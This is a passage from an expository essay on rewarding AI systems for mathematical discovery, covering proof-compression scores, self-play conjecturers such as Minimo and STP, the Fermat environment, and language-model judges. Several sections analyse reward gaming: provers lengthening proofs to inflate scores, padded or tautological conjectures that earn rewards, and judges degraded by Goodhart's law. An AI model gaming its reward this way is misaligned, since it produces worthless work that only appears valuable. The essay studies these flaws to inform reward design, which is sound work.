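Efficiency is defined using a theorem's shortest proof, but a program that scores a library normally has only one proof of each theorem and has to use it. The score then depends partly on who or what wrote that proof.

*Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) compares 96 projects from OpenAI's collection of AI-written mathematics with Mathlib, using the fully expanded proofs that Lean checks. A proof with repeated pieces can be shortened by writing each piece once and reusing it. The AI-written proofs achieve 31% of this possible reduction, compared with 73% for Mathlib. Intermediate claims also make 40% of OpenAI's proofs longer than they would be without them, compared with 13% of Mathlib's.

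Part of the gap comes from Lean's automation, commands that fill in routine steps and can expand into very long proofs. Among proofs that use no automation, the figures are 55% for the AI-written ones and 86% for Mathlib, so the gap narrows from 42 percentage points to 31. Automation explains more of the difference in length, as Aryal finds that OpenAI's proofs are longer mostly because they use more of it.

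Both scores rise when a prover writes a longer proof of the same theorem, which is a serious problem for a measure of value. If a wordy prover turns A's proof of 300 symbols into one of 600, the ratio doubles to 30 and the compression gain rises to 2,380, which puts A above C. A system whose reward includes either score can therefore increase its reward by writing worse proofs. Its builders could shorten every proof as far as they can before scoring it, which brings the measured length closer to m(P) but takes a lot of computing. They could also count the symbols in the source code instead of the expanded proof, so that a call to automation counts as one short command, but then a proof looks short whenever the automation is good at that kind of problem.

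### Hubs and bottlenecks

Barkeshli and colleagues also consider a theorem's position in the dependency graph. A hub is a result that many others use, especially if those others are important too. A bottleneck connects otherwise largely unrelated clusters of results. Their example is the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which connects different fields.

Counting direct uses can find a hub, but it easily misses a bottleneck, because a theorem that connects two fields may have few direct uses. Suppose 500 results in one field depend on 500 in another through a single theorem that only three proofs cite. Removing that theorem would break the proofs of all 500 results that depend on it. A program could detect such bottlenecks by deleting each result in turn and counting how many others lose their proofs. This test can overstate a theorem's importance, because a library usually contains one proof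 per theorem, and another proof might avoid the deleted result. Barkeshli and colleagues therefore suggest that a theorem's importance may also depend on whether its proof has close alternatives.

Rewarding links between distant fields has a similar problem. One can measure the distance between two fields by how rarely proofs use them together. But Gangloff points out that once mathematicians find a valuable link, they use it often, which makes the measured distance small. A fair score would use the graph as it was on the day of the discovery, which requires dates as well as dependencies.

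### Is human mathematics the part that compresses?

The scores above assume that compression is valuable. Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) offer a reason why in *Compression Is All You Need*. They distinguish formal mathematics, which is every valid deduction, from human mathematics, the tiny part that people discover and value. They argue that human mathematics is distinctive because it can be made enormously shorter using many layers of definitions, lemmas and theorems, each built on earlier ones.

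They model this on the way we write numbers. With only the symbol 1, writing 999 takes 999 symbols. If we add names for 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, we can write each number as a sum of named numbers. Then 999 takes 27 symbols (nine hundreds, nine tens and nine ones), and no smaller number needs more. Every number up to 999,999 needs at most 54, so doubling the number of symbols squares the range, even though there are only six names for numbers from 10 to a million.

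Naming every square number instead shortens expressions even more. Four symbols are then always enough, because every whole number is a sum of at most four squares. But this takes 1,000 names for the numbers up to a million. Aksenov and colleagues think that human mathematics is more like naming the powers of ten, since people can remember only a limited number of definitions and need each one to compress a lot.

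This works so well because order does not matter in a sum. Aksenov and colleagues prove that it fails for strings of letters in which order matters, unless the number of names is exponentially large. For example, there are about 10³⁰ strings of 100 letters that use only a and b, but a vocabulary of 1,000 names gives only about 10²⁷ sequences of nine names or fewer, so nearly all the strings need at least ten names. Nearly all strings of 200 letters need at least 20. Names therefore shorten these strings by a constant factor, while powers of ten shorten numbers by a factor that grows with the number.

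A formal proof is a string in which order matters, so one might expect mathematics to behave like the letters. To test this, Aksenov and colleagues measured three properties of about 464,000 definitions, lemmas and theorems from the October 2025 version of Mathlib. Wrapped length is the number of symbols in an item's source code. Unwrapped length is the number of symbols after every name has been replaced with its definition or proof, repeatedly, until only basic symbols remain. Depth is the number of layers in the longest chain of these replacements.

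The unwrapped length roughly doubles with each layer, while the typical wrapped length stays between about 50 and 120 symbols from the bottom of the library to a depth of around 300. The largest result, in algebraic geometry, unwraps to about 10¹⁰⁴ basic symbols, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Doubling over 300 layers accounts for most of that size, since 2³⁰⁰ is about 10⁹⁰. Barkeshli and colleagues put the result's length in Mathlib at about 600 lines.

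This pattern resembles the powers of ten and rules out the models with ordered strings that Aksenov and colleagues tried. However, unwrapped length in Mathlib also grows exponentially with wrapped length, while the powers of ten all have the same wrapped length because each is ten copies of the one before. Ordinary numbers do show this growth, so Aksenov and colleagues suggest that Mathlib mixes entries that resemble powers of ten with entries that resemble ordinary numbers.

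Aksenov and colleagues cannot say which named entries in Mathlib provide substantial compression. The notion of a filter is a good candidate because it covers limits at a point, limits at infinity and one-sided limits, so a single theorem replaces a separate version for each combination. But many named entries are abbreviations or trivial special cases. When Aksenov and colleagues kept only definitions as names, they got little compression. They call finding the right set of names a deep open problem.

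Their evidence that the rest of formal mathematics does not compress is theoretical. One example is a theorem stating that a logical formula with 100 yes-or-no variables is false for every choice of values. For a typical formula of this kind, researchers believe that every proof has to go through an exponentially large number of cases, and that no definition can avoid this. Aksenov and colleagues base this on P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Strictly, the argument needs the stronger conjecture that NP ≠ coNP, which would mean that some formulas of this kind have no short proof. Most experts believe that conjecture too.

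The argument convinces me that human mathematics has to compress, because people could not have written down or understood a proof of 10¹⁰⁴ symbols without compressing it. I find it much less convincing as a way to tell good mathematics from bad. Aksenov and colleagues measured Mathlib, which they treat as a stand-in for human mathematics. They did not measure a comparable library of true but worthless theorems. The pattern they found may mostly reflect tidy organisation. A system that kept storing pointless definitions and building on them could produce it, and so could a large computer program, in which functions stay short however many layers of other functions they call.

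Aryal's results provide a partial comparison. Once automation is set aside, the AI-written proofs are no more compressible than Mathlib's. The two differ mainly in how much of the possible compression they achieve. This suggests that how compressed a library is depends on how carefully its authors write as well as on the mathematics they choose.

### Steering by compression

Aksenov and colleagues propose using compression to guide AI systems. One of their scores, reductive compression, is a result's unwrapped length divided by its wrapped length. They suggest that a system could track the average score as it explores and stay in regions where that average is high. They warn that this could push the system towards abstraction for its own sake.

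Trivial results can also score very high. One Mathlib entry states that zero is infinitesimal, in a number system that includes infinitely small numbers. It is 8 symbols long and unwraps to 3.6 × 10³¹ symbols, so its reductive compression is about 4.5 × 10³⁰. All of that compression comes from the elaborate definition of the number system, so any simple remark about such numbers would also score high. An average over a whole region may still be informative, but the score is nearly useless for choosing between results within the region.

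Their other score, deductive compression, is again the proof-to-statement ratio, measured in wrapped lengths. In Mathlib it is high for deep theorems in algebraic geometry and category theory. Aksenov and colleagues also give an example, which they credit to the logician Sam Buss, where the score can be made as high as one likes. The example is the statement that a given formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols, for some chosen number k. The statement stays short even when k is huge, because k can be written as a formula such as 10^(10^100). But Pavel Pudlák showed in the 1980s that any proof of the statement within the same system has length at least about √k.

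A system rewarded for the ratio could therefore choose the largest k for which it has enough computing time to produce a proof, then a larger k when it gets more time. Each theorem would be hard to prove, and no definition could make its proof short. Logicians care about the general pattern, but Aksenov and colleagues say few people would find the individual theorems very interesting.

Their remedy adapts PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. It models a reader who starts at some result in the library and usually moves from each result to one that it uses, most often to those it uses most. Following only these links would always lead to the axioms and basic definitions, so the reader occasionally jumps to another result instead, favoring those with high compression scores. A result's final score is the share of time the reader spends there. The score is high for results with high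 compression and for those that support them, which helps a minor lemma used to prove several major theorems.

This handles hubs better than a count of direct uses, but it does not obviously deal with Buss's example. Nothing in the library uses those theorems, so the reader never reaches them by following references. But if the jumps favour high scores, and one theorem's score is a billion times higher than the rest, nearly every jump lands on it. Aksenov and colleagues recognise that the reader's visits could become concentrated on the highest-scoring results, and expect to tune the balance between steps and jumps. Capping extreme scores would probably help more. Aksenov and colleagues have not yet compared the final scores with mathematicians' judgements.

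## Training a system on problems it sets itself

Unlike a compression score, which ranks results that a library already contains, a training reward changes the system that produces the results. In reinforcement learning, a program tries something, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts its settings to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. A discovery system that learns this way gets better at producing whatever earns a high reward, including things its designers never wanted. Researchers have mainly tried rewarding either statements that the system's own prover can barely prove or concepts that mathematicians already consider important.

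### Minimo: exercises from the axioms

Programs that play Go can improve by playing against themselves, because the opponent gets stronger at the same rate as the player. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) points out that a prover has no opponent, only a set of statements to prove. If the statements are all too hard, the prover proves none of them and has nothing to learn from. A conjecturer can take the opponent's place by setting problems of the right difficulty.

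In *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation*, Poesia, Broman and colleagues (2024) present Minimo, a program that starts with only axioms and trains on problems it sets itself. They ran it separately on propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not"), whole-number arithmetic and groups. A single neural network writes the conjectures and guides the search for proofs. The network starts with random settings, so it has had no prior training on mathematics.

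A network with random settings would normally produce gibberish. Minimo prevents this by restricting the network to symbols that can continue a well-formed statement. In ordinary notation, "2 + 1 =" could continue with a number but not with a second equals sign. Every finished conjecture is therefore well-formed, though most are false or too hard to prove. At first, the prover proves only 10–20% of them.

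When the prover succeeds, Minimo estimates the statement's difficulty from the probabilities that the network gave to the steps of the proof. If a proof has three steps with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/10, the whole proof has a probability of 1/80. The less likely the proof, the harder the statement was for this prover. Minimo labels the least likely 10% of proofs in each batch "hard", the most likely 50% "trivial" and the rest "easy". It trains the network to write statements that fit a given label, so that the network can generate hard ones in the next round.

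Minimo also learns from failed attempts, by a method called hindsight relabelling. Suppose the prover fails to prove the conjecture 2 + 1 = 0 but derives 2 + 1 = 3 along the way. Minimo records this as a successful proof of 2 + 1 = 3, removes the steps that the proof did not need, and trains both the conjecturer and the prover on it. It skips statements it has already seen, since facts such as 0 = 0 would otherwise dominate the data. When Poesia and colleagues switched relabelling off, the conjecturer came to propose only easy statements.

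Training ran for five rounds of 200 conjectures each. In group theory, the average proof grew from 2.67 steps to 5, and the longest from 4 to 9. The prover also improved on human-written problems it had never trained on. These were 35 theorems from a logic textbook by Stephen Kleene and 10 levels of the Natural Number Game, a popular introduction to Lean. Only the final version of the prover proved that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1 for all n and m, which requires induction on m.

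Minimo's conjectures were useful exercises but poor mathematics. In the last round, the group-theory conjecture with the longest proof was that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))). Here e is the identity, so both sides equal e, and the proof takes nine steps mainly because there are so many e's to remove. Poesia and colleagues acknowledge that Minimo mostly found harder conjectures by making the statements longer and more complicated, and they attribute this to its fixed library. Minimo proves everything from the axioms and never stores a definition or a lemma, so it cannot state a deep fact briefly, and padding a statement is the easiest way to make it hard to prove.

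### STP: barely provable statements

*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) applies the same idea to Lean and another proof checker, Isabelle. Its Self-play Theorem Prover starts from a language model that can already write formal proofs. Such a model can train on its own correct proofs, but it soon stops improving because it has proved every statement it can. In one experiment, a prover at that stage made 2.5 million attempts at the 79,000 statements it had not yet proved, and 131 succeeded.

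In STP, one model serves as both conjecturer and prover. The conjecturer receives a theorem, its proof and one lemma from that proof, and writes a new, related statement. The prover makes 32 separate attempts at each new statement and at each problem it has not yet proved in LeanWorkbook, a collection of about 89,000 problems in Lean. It then trains on the proofs that the proof checker accepts. The conjecturer trains only on statements that the prover proved in 1 to 8 of its 32 attempts.

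The table shows how this rule treats four statements. The numbers of successes are invented.

| Statement | Successes in 32 attempts | Pass rate | Rewarded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes | 0 | 0% | No |
| B. If p and q are primes greater than 3, then 24 divides p² − q² | 2 | 6.25% | Yes |
| C. n² + n is always even | 30 | 93.75% | No |
| D. n² + n + 41 is always either prime or a product of two whole numbers greater than 1 | 2 | 6.25% | Yes |

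The prover never proved A, so it has no proof of A to train on, and its failures don't show whether A is false or only too hard. The prover can already handle C, so more proofs of it would teach it little. B is barely within the prover's ability, and its two proofs contain steps that the prover rarely gets right. Rewarding the conjecturer for B makes it more likely to generate similar statements. As the prover improves, B's pass rate will rise above 25%, and the conjecturer will have to generate harder statements.

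D is a disguised tautology. Every whole number greater than 1 is either prime or a product of two whole numbers greater than 1, by the definition of "prime", so the formula n² + n + 41 is irrelevant. But a prover might well fail to notice this in 30 of 32 attempts, because it starts by trying to factor the formula or work out when it gives a prime. D would then have the same pass rate as B and earn the same reward.

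The pass rate measures how hard a statement is for one prover at one time. Euclid's theorem on the primes would probably score like C, because the existing libraries used to train the prover include it. The estimate is also rough. If the prover has a 1% chance of proving a statement on each attempt, all 32 attempts will still fail 72% of the time, and the statement will score like A.

Dong and Ma select conjectures by more than difficulty. The proof of a new statement must use the lemma that the conjecturer received, which discourages conjectures unrelated to that lemma. They also divide the length of each conjecture's shortest correct proof by the length of its statement, and discard the fifth of the conjectures with the lowest ratios. This removes long statements with short proofs. Finally, they reweight the remaining conjectures so that the set resembles the unproved LeanWorkbook problems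 as closely as possible. People wrote the original problems, so this last step brings human judgement about relevant topics into the reward.

D could still get through. Its two proofs might happen to use the right lemma, and if both are long-winded, its ratio will be high, because the filter uses the shortest proof that the prover found and not the shortest one that exists. One conjecture that Dong and Ma print to illustrate the conjecturer's output is not much better than D. It is the claim that if a, b and c are positive and add up to 1, then

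a/a² + b/b² + c/c² ≥ 3/4 and 1/(a + b + c)² + 1/(b + c + a)² + 1/(c + a + b)² ≥ 3/4.

The first sum is 1/a + 1/b + 1/c, which is always at least 9, and the second is exactly 3. Dong and Ma print this example only to show the format, so it may never have earned a reward. But one of the three examples they chose to show the quality of the last round is the claim that dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1, when the remainder is always 0. They call this conjecture somewhat unusual, but suggest that it may help the model connect its techniques in algebra and number theory.

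The conjectures worked well as exercises. The prover could prove nearly half of them at the stage where only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at the existing problems succeeded. After 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs in Lean, STP had proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook, compared with about 13% for the best earlier system. Many of the remaining statements were faulty. Dong and Ma checked 20 by hand and found that 13 had no proof, often because they left out an assumption. Dong and Ma also report that STP proved 65.0% of miniF2F, a standard set of school-level problems, and 8 of 644 problems from the Putnam undergraduate competition. These were records for provers that write a whole proof at once, but newer provers have far exceeded them.

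### What came after STP

According to *LeanConjecturer* (2025), STP's conjectures tend to concentrate on a few topics even when the starting theorems are varied, and its training can become unstable because the problems keep changing as the model learns. *Opensir* describes a self-play system that rewards problems for exploring distinct concepts as well as for being suitably hard.

*ImProver 2* (2026), which trains language models to improve existing proofs, guards more directly against statements like D. Its system can split off part of a proof as a separate goal. The system discards the new goal if it repeats an earlier goal, only restates the goal it came from, or can be proved in a single automated step. The rest of the proof must also use what the new goal introduces, either directly or through another useful goal. The automation test would catch D if one of Lean's commands looked up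 the definition of a prime, but not otherwise.

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, ask when a loop like STP's can keep going. They treat all theorems as a network, linking two only if every prover of the kind under study succeeds about equally often on both. They assume that the conjecturer can find a theorem's neighbours efficiently, and that a prover trained on a sample of theorems becomes good at nearly all theorems of the same sort. Their conjecturer takes random steps from the current theorems to neighbouring ones.

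They also assume that the network is infinite and well connected. For any finite set of theorems, the number of links leading out of the set must be at least some fixed positive fraction of the sum of its members' link counts. An endless line of theorems fails because only two links lead out of any stretch of it, however long. An endlessly branching tree in which every theorem has three neighbours passes, because the link counts of any n theorems sum to 3n and at least n + 2 links lead out of the set, which is more than a third of that sum.

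Under these assumptions, Chen and Li prove that the number of theorems the prover can handle grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Self-play would then not run out of problems, but the proof does not show whether the theorems of a real formal system form such a network. A large number of theorems is also not much of an achievement in itself. Chen and Li point out that the theorems could just be more and more complicated arithmetic problems, and they cite Minimo's long statements and STP's need for filters as signs of this problem in practice.

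Chen and Li therefore propose a second objective, which counts all theorems within a fixed number of steps of one that the prover can already prove. Suppose two provers can each prove six theorems, but the first prover's theorems are close together and the second's are spread over two separate clusters. The first prover's theorems share most of their neighbours, so the second prover has more neighbours in total and a better base for further progress. Chen and Li design a conjecturer that favours this kind of spread by comparing where random walks from different theorems tend to end up.

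*Machine Learning and Information Theory Concepts Towards an AI Mathematician* similarly proposes judging a library by how many statements it makes feasible to prove. Both approaches have the same weakness, since a prover could score well by covering many kinds of trivia.

### Fermat: a reward for known concepts

A reward for rediscovery gives no credit for padding, because the list of valuable items is fixed in advance. Tsoukalas and colleagues built an environment called Fermat to reward rediscovery. Its state is a network of all the definitions, conjectures and theorems found so far, with links showing what each was made from. Most actions apply a rule to existing items. Nine rules, modelled on HR's, make definitions. For example, repeating "add 1" gives addition, repeating addition gives multiplication, and setting the two inputs of multiplication equal gives squares. Four other rules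 make conjectures, and two further actions send a conjecture to an automated prover to prove or refute it.

The reward is 1 if an action produces an item on a list of known mathematics, and 0 otherwise. For number theory, the list has 180 items, mostly from an introductory book, ranging from basic properties of divisibility to Goldbach's conjecture. Another 67 items concern a finite field with 27 elements, a small number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Some concepts appear more than once because the rules can produce them in different ways. For instance, "even" can be defined as "divisible by 2" or "twice some number".

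Most actions earn nothing, so the reward gives little guidance during a run. Tsoukalas and colleagues therefore choose actions with a second score, called an interestingness measure. It is a short Python program that rates an item using facts such as how many steps it took to build, how many examples it has, and how many later items use it. At each step, Fermat samples definitions, favoring those with high scores, and tries some actions on them. It then picks an action, favoring those with high-scoring results. The researchers use the 0/1 reward to judge the measure, so the best measure is the one that leads to the most items on the list.

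A method called EvoAbstract searches for good measures, keeping four separate populations of programs. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, reads some of the best programs in a population and writes new ones, and Fermat tests each in 16 runs. Every eight rounds, the model also saves useful pieces of code from the best programs as functions for later programs to use. Without this last step, EvoAbstract is essentially the same as an older method, FunSearch, so comparing the two shows how much the saved functions help.

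The table gives the average number of listed items Fermat reached in a 60-second run from each of three starting points. The first has only zero, "add 1" and equality, and the second also has basic arithmetic.

| Measure | From zero | From arithmetic | Finite field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 4.68 | 4.44 | 2.33 |
| HR's applicability | 4.95 | 5.71 | 2.89 |
| HR's preference for few construction steps | 8.23 | 8.55 | 5.38 |
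| Five HR measures with equal weights | 6.57 | 5.93 | 3.93 |
| Programs from GPT-4o, average of 64 | 5.26 | 6.46 | 2.36 |
| Programs from GPT-4o, best of 64 | 8.21 | 9.45 | 3.50 |
| FunSearch | 10.23 | 22.41 | 11.34 |
| EvoAbstract | 9.62 | 23.98 | 9.82 |

Evolving the programs clearly helped. Starting from arithmetic, FunSearch and EvoAbstract both reached more than twice as many items as any hand-written measure. EvoAbstract's saved functions made no clear difference. It beat FunSearch from only one of the three starting points, by about 1.6 items, and its results there had a standard deviation of 10.5 over four searches. Tsoukalas and colleagues observe that from the other two, EvoAbstract improved quickly and then levelled off because the saved functions made it harder for the model to produce anything different.

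HR's best measure was the preference for few construction steps. This fits Lenat and Brown's explanation that AM succeeded because elementary concepts have short definitions. Such a measure will do well on a list of elementary concepts, but Tsoukalas and colleagues point out that it cannot lead a system to more complex ones by itself.

### What the winning programs reward

The best EvoAbstract program for the first starting point adds up ten weighted scores. The largest weight, 0.2, goes to the share of the theory's items that the scored item was built from or has led to. Depth and the number of direct links get 0.15 each. Smaller weights go to features including the balance of examples and non-examples, the variety of rules in the item's history, and whether the item is a proved theorem. The program then multiplies the total by 1.3 for concepts and 1.2 for conjectures.

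The names of these scores can be misleading. The "uniqueness" score is the number of examples that are not also non-examples, divided by one more than the total number of examples. Nothing can be both an example and a non-example, so a concept with n distinct examples always scores n/(n + 1), which increases with the number of examples but does not measure uniqueness.

The winning programs also differ in which items they favour. FunSearch's best program for the first starting point favours recent items, while an EvoAbstract program that did well on the finite field favours old ones. This could reflect a real difference between the two tasks, or it could be an accident, since the search selects a program for its total effect and keeps any useless parts.

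Starting from zero, Fermat reached addition, multiplication, divisibility and the function that counts a number's divisors. When it started from arithmetic, it also reached powers and primes. It did worse at finding the listed conjectures. In the field with 27 elements, adding three copies of any element gives 0. Fermat defined the operation x + x + x, but never conjectured that the result is always 0. The measures rated equality too highly, so Fermat produced many redundant or vacuous statements. By the time it discovered primes, its network was so large that it rarely chose the actions that would have developed them.

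### From textbook concepts to new ones

Tsoukalas and colleagues hope this approach will eventually lead to new mathematics. Known concepts are a reasonable place to start, because nobody has to argue about whether finding the primes was a success. The measures may also carry over to other subjects. They use only general facts, such as counts of examples and links, so a program could compute them wherever Fermat's rules apply.

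However, the reward gives no credit for a new concept, because a concept that nobody has defined cannot be on the list. If the list omitted the highly divisible numbers that AM found, for example, they would score 0, the same as a pointless concept, and a measure that led to them would leave less time for finding listed ones. The search therefore favours measures that lead to concepts already in textbooks.

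Tsoukalas and colleagues also judged the final programs by the same lists that had guided the search, and ran a separate search for each starting point. The high scores show that the search worked, but they are weak evidence that the measures generalise. A stronger test would be to find a measure in number theory and use it unchanged in the finite field. Another would be to remove everything about primes from the list during the search, then check whether the winning measure still led to primes.

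Even a measure that passed both tests would have transferred only from one set of elementary concepts to another. AM's rules also worked well on concepts close to the ones it started with, but became less useful further away.

### Rediscovering homology

Aggarwal and colleagues also use a known concept as their test, but they keep it out of the reward. In 1758 Euler conjectured that V − E + F = 2 for every polyhedron with V vertices, E edges and F faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A square picture frame with 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces gives 0, because it has a hole. In 1895 Poincaré found a version that takes holes into account:

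V − E + F = b₀ − b₁ + b₂.

Here b₀ is the number of separate pieces. For surfaces like the cube and the frame, b₁ is twice the number of holes and b₂ is 1, so the right-hand side is 1 − 0 + 1 = 2 for the cube and 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 for the frame. These three numbers come from homology, a branch of mathematics that uses algebra to define and count holes. The system had to find both sides of the equation and relate them, using data about surfaces and some linear algebra, the mathematics of tables of numbers.

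A program divides each surface into triangles, and the data for that surface are two tables. One lists the vertices at the ends of each edge, and the other lists the edges around each triangle. The surfaces include spheres, tori (ring-shaped surfaces), Klein bottles (closed surfaces with no distinct inside and outside), and combinations of separate surfaces.

Two agents learn by reinforcement. The conjecturing agent controls a program that fits formulas to data. The program first looks for equations that hold for some of the surfaces, then joins them with "and", "not" and "implies". The skeptical agent controls which surfaces the conjecturing agent sees. For example, it could add tori after the conjecturing agent proposes that V − E + F is always 2.

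The system translates each statement into Lean and tries to prove it. If it finds a proof and the statement passes simple checks for triviality, the round ends, the conjecturing agent receives a large reward, and the skeptical agent receives an equally large penalty. Otherwise, the round ends after 50 steps. The conjecturing agent also gets a small reward for longer statements, as a crude stand-in for complexity.

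This reward does not refer to holes or to V − E + F, so the experiment is a better test than Fermat's of whether simple pressures can lead to a concept that people value. Aggarwal and colleagues report that the system completed the task. A statement such as "if b₀ = 1, b₁ = 0 and b₂ = 1, then V − E + F = 2" was enough to complete it. All the experiments ran on an ordinary laptop.

Most of the experiments are ablations, in which the researchers remove part of the system and compare the result with the full version over 15 test rounds. They also ran the formula-fitting program without the agents to show how hard the search is. One measure counts proved statements that contain V − E + F or one of the b's. The researchers describe these as weaker evidence than a statement that relates the two sides. They conclude that the results support their main claim that the right combination of simple processes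 can produce a sense of what is interesting that matches people's surprisingly well.

Ablations can show that the agents contributed something, but the choice of variables had already done much of the work. The formula-fitting program could use the sizes of the tables, their ranks and their nullities. The rank of a table is the number of its rows that are independent of one another, and the nullity is the number of columns minus the rank. If r₁ and r₂ are the ranks of the two tables, then

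b₀ = V − r₁, b₁ = (E − r₁) − r₂, b₂ = F − r₂.

The quantity in brackets is a nullity, and so is all of b₂, so the program needed at most one subtraction to form each b. The proof is also short, because the ranks cancel in b₀ − b₁ + b₂ and leave V − E + F. For a triangular pyramid, V = 4, E = 6 and F = 4, and both ranks are 3, so the three b's are 1, 0 and 1, and both sides equal 2. Much of the historical achievement was describing surfaces by tables like these and seeing that their ranks were worth calculating, and the system was given both ideas at the start.

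The operators revealed less about the answer, since they were only addition, subtraction, multiplication, equality and the basic logical connectives. But the researchers also had to choose suitable surfaces, because a program is unlikely to detect b₀ or b₂ unless they vary. In the easiest version, they supplied b₀ = 1 and b₂ = 1 as known facts, so the system only had to find a statement like "if b₁ = 0, then V − E + F = 2".

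Aggarwal and colleagues expect most datasets to suggest a fairly natural choice of variables. That may be true in fields with well-established invariants, but it is less plausible in a field as new as topology was in Euler's time. The mathematician Michael Harris had already proposed a stricter test, which the team came across only after running their experiments. A program would start from Euclid's axioms and make its own constructions, with no time limit, and the test would be whether it discovered V − E + F.

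## Using language models to propose and judge conjectures

Fermat scores each concept with a short program, so it can only reward what the program measures. Another approach is to ask a language model whether something is interesting. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including remarks about what people find important or dull, so their answers may reflect qualities that nobody has managed to turn into a formula. According to Gangloff, asking a language model is now the most common way to decide whether a result is interesting. The same models can also write the conjectures.

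### OMNI: a model as a stand-in for human interest

*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) tried this idea on agents that learn in game worlds, which offer endless tasks to practise. Earlier methods chose tasks on which the agent's success rate was changing, much as STP favours statements its prover can barely prove. But many learnable tasks are pointless variations, such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood once the agent can collect one.

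OMNI prompts a language model with a description of the world, the tasks the agent already does well and a list of candidate tasks, and the model predicts which candidates people would find interesting to learn next. If the model labels a task boring, OMNI multiplies that task's weight in the random selection by 0.001.

One test used a simplified version of the game Minecraft. The researchers mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, mostly repetitions, and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. Agents that practised tasks at random learned 3 of the 15 interesting tasks, and agents that chose tasks based on how their success rates were changing learned 9. Agents that also used GPT-3's judgment of which tasks were interesting learned 14. Replacing GPT-3 with an ideal judge made almost no difference.

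The researchers could build an ideal judge because they had decided in advance which tasks were interesting. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-3 could recognise repetition, which is useful, but mathematics has no predetermined set of interesting problems. Zhang and colleagues also expected Goodhart's law to apply to their judge. Training a task generator to maximise the judge's ratings might make those ratings unreliable, so they suggest updating the judge with human ratings as often as necessary.

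A follow-up, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), adds a second check. After a model writes a new task, a model is prompted separately to compare it with the most similar tasks in an archive and judge whether it is interestingly new. One reason to separate writing from judging is that models are often better at evaluating a solution than at producing a good one.

### Moonshine: moving an old question to a new setting

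*Moonshine* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) describes an agent whose main purpose is to generate mathematical conjectures. The agent looks for the central idea of a classical problem and tries to apply that idea elsewhere. The paper's example starts from the Jacobian conjecture, which was still open at the time.

A map's Jacobian determinant measures how the map stretches or flips small regions. If it is never zero, the map sends points that are close enough together to different places, but it can still send distant points to the same place. For example, the map that takes (x, y) to (eˣ cos y, eˣ sin y) has determinant e²ˣ, which is always positive, yet it sends (x, y) and (x, y + 2π) to the same point. The Jacobian conjecture held that this cannot happen for polynomial maps of complex numbers whose determinant is never zero.

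Moonshine asked the same question about simple neural networks with n inputs, N hidden units and n outputs:

F(x) = Aσ(Bx + c).

Here A and B are tables of numbers, c is a list of numbers, and σ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. The Neural Jacobian Conjecture is that if the Jacobian determinant of F is positive everywhere, no two inputs give the same output.

When N = n, the proof is short because none of F's three steps can map two points to the same point. For N = n + 1, Moonshine found one proof using GPT-5.5-pro and another using DeepSeek-V4-pro, and a third was found interactively with ChatGPT. The conjecture is open for N ≥ n + 2. A wide enough network can closely approximate the map with eˣ on any bounded region, including its collisions, so the conjecture can hold for wide networks only if every such approximation has a zero or negative determinant somewhere outside that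 region.

The partial proofs are evidence that the conjecture might be true. Chen and Jiang argue that the conjecture is valuable because it would show how a special structure turns a local property into a global one. Their argument is reasonable, but they developed the system, and the argument concerns a single example.

### MECA: keeping conjectures that are partly solved

*MECA* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, released in July, that does more to reject candidates. It starts from published papers or a broad open problem and writes a "seed", which names the closest known result and proposes an advance on it. A critic rejects seeds that restate known results, follow directly from them or only vary a parameter.

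Other agents then look for partial arguments, which the researchers call mechanisms. Each mechanism records what it assumes, what it proves and what gap remains. In one example, the goal is to show that two similar versions of an optimisation method take similar steps. A comparison argument proves this if both steps end inside a certain region, but it remains to be proved that they do.

Another agent compares these arguments with the conjecture. If they prove no meaningful part of it, MECA keeps exploring. If they seem to prove or refute all of it, MECA sets the conjecture aside because it may no longer be open. MECA looks for conjectures with substantial partial support and one to three precise gaps. Finally, a "challenger" that has not seen the arguments tries to prove or refute the conjecture directly.

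In effect, MECA defines a worthwhile conjecture as one that is already partly solved. This makes sense for someone choosing a project, since they have a place to start. But it would exclude any conjecture that no one yet knows how to approach, as was the case with Goldbach's for well over a century.

Long and colleagues first tested whether MECA could reconstruct the main results of 20 papers published after 2023. For each paper, MECA received anonymised summaries of seven earlier papers and could propose up to three conjectures. A simpler system received the same material, wrote a draft, and criticised and revised it five times. An independent evaluator then scored the closest conjecture from each system. Long and colleagues do not specify in the main text whether the evaluator was a person or a model.

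| Match with the paper's result | Maximum | MECA | Simpler system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | 20 | 18.0 | 15.5 |
| Assumptions | 15 | 11.5 | 8.0 |
| Conclusion | 30 | 21.0 | 15.0 |
| Rates, constants and thresholds | 20 | 12.5 | 7.0 |
| Limits and counterexamples | 15 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| Total | 100 | 69.0 | 48.0 |

Neither system could look up these papers, but the language models behind both may have learned about some of them in training. That would probably help both systems, so the 21-point gap is more informative than MECA's score of 69.

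In the second test, a separate AI prover called QED spent up to five hours on each of 100 MECA conjectures. Given only the statements, it proved 35, refuted 11 and left 54 unresolved. The researchers attribute 44 of the unresolved cases to the difficulty of the mathematics and 10 to faults in the conjecture, such as a missing assumption. These results are good evidence that MECA writes precise statements, but much weaker evidence that the statements are valuable, because a dull statement can also be precise, and can be easy or hard to prove.

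### Recording how theorems build on one another

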